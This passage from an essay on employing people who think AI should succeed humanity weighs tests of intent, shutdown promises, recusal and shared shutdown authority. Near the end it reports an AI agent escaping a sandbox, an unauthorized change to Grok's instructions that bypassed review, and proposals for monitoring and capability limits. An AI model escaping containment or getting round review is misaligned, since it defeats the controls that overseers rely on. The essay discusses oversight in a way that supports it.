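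One response is to draw the line earlier when the possible harm is greater. Courts already do this to some extent. *§ 27.06 Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts*, from the same treatise, lists the seriousness of the threatened crime among the factors that let a court convict at an earlier point, along with the strength of the evidence of intent. But if seriousness were enough by itself, the possible death of everyone would move the line back to the March essay. The size of a harm doesn't make it any more likely that a particular person intends it, so where the line falls has to depend mainly on the evidence of intent.

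Clear evidence of intent does not settle whether the state may punish a plan that nobody has begun to carry out. In *Why Is It Wrong to Punish Thought?* (2018), the law professor Gabriel Mendlow rejects the usual explanations for the ban on punishing thought: that thoughts are harmless, blameless or impossible to prove. If those were the real reasons, a dangerous and well-documented thought would lose its protection. He argues that people have a right of mental integrity, which forbids the state to control their thoughts, and that a state may not punish what it may not control. A reply, *Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish* (2019), accepts that the powers to punish and to control are linked but argues that Mendlow has the link backwards.

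In *Think Again*, Wallace-Wolf (2021) gives a different reason. Thinking partly consists of forming beliefs and intentions that seem justified at the time, including odious ones, so a person who may not form them is not free to think. An engineer might conclude that she ought to free a model, intend to do it for a week, and then see her mistake. On Wallace-Wolf's view, the state should not punish her for what she believed and intended that week. But an employer who learned of the plan during the week could still take away her access. That would stop her from acting on the intention without punishing her for forming it, provided the employer did no more than the danger required.

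Motive matters less once someone has acted. In *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes* (2020), Mendlow argues that the state should punish a criminal act and not treat the accompanying state of mind as a separate wrong. By that principle, a court should not give someone who stole a model to benefit future machines extra punishment for her beliefs.

### Three tests on four people

An employer can act sooner than a prosecutor, but it needs some way to decide when. Courts in other settings have used three tests that it could borrow:

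- **Intent:** does the person plan to use the job for a forbidden purpose?
- **Impairment of duty:** would the person's view prevent or substantially impair their work, as American judges ask about jurors who oppose the death penalty?
- **Objectionable manifestation:** has the person expressed the view in a way that justifies a penalty, as a British court asked about Kristie Higgs's Facebook posts?

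The four people below all think that AI should eventually succeed humanity, and none of them is planning to break a rule.

| | Intent | Impairment of duty | Objectionable manifestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer who argues for succession but follows every instruction | Acceptable | Acceptable | Depends on how he argues |
| The author of a model's behavioral rules | Acceptable | Unclear | Acceptable |
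| A safety lead who won't promise to shut a system down | Acceptable | Unfit for this role | Acceptable |
| A chief executive | Acceptable | Unclear | Depends on whether he speaks for the company |

The tests differ most on the safety lead. She has no plan to disobey, and she has told her manager, politely and in private, that she doesn't know what she would do if the alarm went off. This counts against her only under the impairment test, which seems to give the right answer because shutting the system down is a large part of her job. The answer would be the same if her reason had nothing to do with succession, for example, if she feared that hospitals depended on the model.

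Her manager should still find out exactly what she refuses to promise. She might agree to shut the system down whenever the alarm sounds but not whenever an executive tells her to. An executive could order a shutdown to hide evidence, so her reservation might make her better at the job.

The engineer could be penalized only under the test of objectionable manifestation. He may face discipline if he tells a colleague that her children are obsolete, but not for writing calm essays. Employers can apply this test more easily than the others because they can point to what he said. But it is a poor way to identify dangerous people, since a rude person may be harmless and a saboteur has good reason to be pleasant. If an employer disciplines the engineer for insulting a colleague, it should treat the insult like any other.

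Whether the impairment test excludes the person writing the rules depends largely on which version of successionism she holds. Under Samuel's definition, which Torres quotes, successionists think it is wrong even to align AIs with human values. If she believes that, she would be writing rules whose purpose she considers immoral, and the test would probably exclude her. If she only thinks that AIs might make worthy heirs in a thousand years, her view may never affect what she writes. To find out, an employer could give her a few difficult cases and read what she drafts.

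A chief executive can do a great deal to bring about succession and still pass the intent test, because many of his decisions are lawful and he makes the company's rules. If he can also redefine his own duties, the impairment test has no fixed standard to measure him against. A chief executive can also hardly speak only for himself. When Musk called humanity a "biological bootloader" in October 2026, many people took him to mean that superintelligence should replace the species, according to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). One of them, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, called it terrifying. An engineer with a few hundred followers could have posted the same sentence without anyone asking what it meant for his company.

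A person who secretly plans sabotage would fail the intent test if anybody knew about the plan, but in practice he would probably pass all three tests.

### Choices that break no rule

Discretionary decisions are the hardest case because a belief can influence them without any breach of duty. If an employer lets managers test a model for two to four weeks, a successionist manager who always chooses two has done nothing forbidden.

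She also did nothing unusual by letting her values affect her judgment. A colleague who dreads extinction will probably choose four weeks because of that fear, and few people would call that misconduct.

Catching such an influence from results alone would take a long time. Suppose that in close calls about whether to release a model, an unbiased manager approves release 50% of the time and the successionist approves it 60% of the time. These numbers are invented, but a difference of ten percentage points would matter. To have an 80% chance of noticing it, while raising a false alarm about only 5% of unbiased managers, the company would need to see about

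(1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.49)² / 0.10² ≈ 194

of her decisions. At one close call a week, that is nearly four years. A chief executive who made four such decisions a year would have to stay in office for almost half a century.

Even a clear pattern would not be enough to identify its cause. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, as saying that organizations converge on bringing AI about faster and "giving more of oneself to it", whatever their original goal. If roon is right, a manager with no opinion about humanity's future might approve just as many releases because she wants the company to succeed.

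An employer can make these decisions easier to judge by limiting the reasons that count. It could tell everyone on the release team that the possible happiness of future machines is not a reason to accept more danger to people. A successionist could follow this instruction, just as a judge can apply a law he would have voted against. If the company also asked for written reasons before each decision, a reviewer could check whether the reasons supported the decision. The dispute over Warren was easier to examine than a dispute over unexplained choices would have been, because he had put some of his charging decisions into policies.

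But people can write down respectable reasons that aren't their real ones, and sometimes they don't know what their real ones are. An employer can reduce a belief's influence on discretionary decisions but can never prove that the influence is gone.

### Asking for a promise instead of agreement

An employer that can't find out what people believe can still ask them to commit to specific actions. It might ask a safety lead to promise that if the monitoring system reports a model copying itself, she will shut the model down within ten minutes and argue about it afterwards. She could sign this honestly while thinking that AIs will one day deserve the Earth. Someone who loves humanity but distrusts the monitoring system might refuse. The promise covers the shutdown the employer needs, whereas agreeing that humanity should survive doesn't settle what either person would do after such a report.

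A liar would sign the promise too, and no list of duties covers every emergency. Someone who means the promise and later breaks it is a harder problem. Suppose the safety lead signs in January and works with the same model every day. By October she is convinced that it can suffer. When the alarm goes off, she spends 20 minutes wondering whether she is about to kill someone. She was sincere in January, so no question then could have revealed the problem. Her employer can ask her again every few months and let her step aside without losing pay, but some people won't know that they have changed until the alarm goes off.

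A promise also has to be specific enough that people know when they have broken it. Several AI companies made public commitments to human control in November 2026, and a company might be tempted to have its staff sign one.

OpenAI's statement of 30 November says that people must remain in control of the future. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". This makes the company's aim clear, but an engineer couldn't work out from it what duty requires when a model has passed nine safety tests and failed the tenth. OpenAI's other documents are no more precise. *Built for broad benefit* requires powerful systems to remain "subject to human control", while *How we think about safety and alignment* explains its principle of human control as developing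 AI that "elevates humanity and promotes democratic ideals".

The wording can also change. OpenAI now believes that AI should maximize human empowerment, but its *Our principles* allows for periods when the company might have to trade some empowerment away. An employee who had sworn to maximize empowerment would then have to break her oath or disobey her instructions.

One part of the November statement that could become a real duty is its proposal to limit how capable superintelligence may be relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Once the limit had a number, a company could require its head of training to stop there until a named group had approved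 the monitoring. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not set the first limit, say who would check compliance, or explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI's conduct is a better model for a duty than its core belief. Constantin reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company stopped training and testing its strongest models in September when an AI agent got out of a sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. A successionist can promise to follow the instruction "Pause testing if an agent leaves its sandbox," and others can check a log to see whether he did.

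According to Mills, Dario Amodei has complained that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". His own position is more detailed. Castro says he wants to slow or stop deployment in some circumstances, including when AI helps to develop the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision. But someone would have to define "adequate" before an engineer could promise to insist on such supervision.

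Not everyone thinks Amodei meets his own standard. Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that trying to replace people with machines is incompatible with a truly democratic approach to AI, because nobody voted for it. A handoverist could sign a pledge of human control in good faith if he thought people should keep control until they freely decided to give it up.

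The companies haven't worked out how humans would stay in charge. Mowshowitz discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, to use AI monitoring and to keep well-aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones. This would require a cap on the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. An employer that required an oath to "human control" would therefore be asking its staff to swear to an unfinished plan, and the oath would mostly test whether they agreed with the slogan.

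### When a promise is not enough

A company can also arrange the work so that less depends on any one person's promise. The simplest method is recusal. A researcher who has argued that models deserve more freedom could stay out of decisions about how much freedom they get, as a judge stays out of lawsuits involving a company whose shares she owns. The researcher would keep the rest of her job, and nobody would have to decide whether she was dangerous.

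A technologist who recuses herself from a decision can still talk to the people who make it, and they may ask for her advice because she knows more than they do. Recusal also works badly for someone whose belief bears on nearly everything she does. If the person writing a model's rules withdrew from every question about what humans and AIs owe each other, she might have little left to write.

Sharing authority over irreversible decisions gives better protection if the company treats starting something dangerous differently from stopping it. Suppose each of two people has a 1 in 50 chance of refusing to shut down a model when they should. If either can shut it down alone, the chance that neither does is 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 2,500. If both have to agree, the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 25, which is worse than relying on one person. So a release should require both people's agreement,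 but either should be able to shut the model down alone.

This arithmetic assumes they decide independently. Two friends who formed their view of AI together might both hesitate, and a junior employee might approve whatever a senior one has already signed. A company could choose people from different teams, but if it chose them by their opinions about humanity, it would be testing beliefs again.

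Reviewing finished work catches different problems. A second person can read a draft of a model's rules or repeat a safety test, whatever the first person's motives were. But reviewers can check only the work that reaches them. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization and circumvented the existing review process. The company promised new checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. Reviewers may also miss a slant spread thinly over hundreds of reasonable choices, because detecting one might take 194 decisions.

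If an employer still wants to remove someone, it should first tell her what she has supposedly done, show her the evidence, and let her respond to someone with no stake in the outcome. It can suspend her access in the meantime while continuing to pay her. A hearing would have been useful in the disputes over Devin Kim at xAI and the three safety researchers at OpenAI, where employer and employees gave incompatible accounts of the dismissals. Hearings would also make it harder for a manager to get rid of a critic by calling her a successionist.

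A hearing can only weigh the evidence that exists, so it would probably clear a careful saboteur, and it might clear a manager whose decisions really had drifted if four years of data hadn't yet accumulated. It would also be of little use against a chief executive who appoints the panel. If he also controls the shareholders' votes, only a court or a regulator could give the case an independent hearing, and either would need a law defining his duties to decide whether he had breached them.
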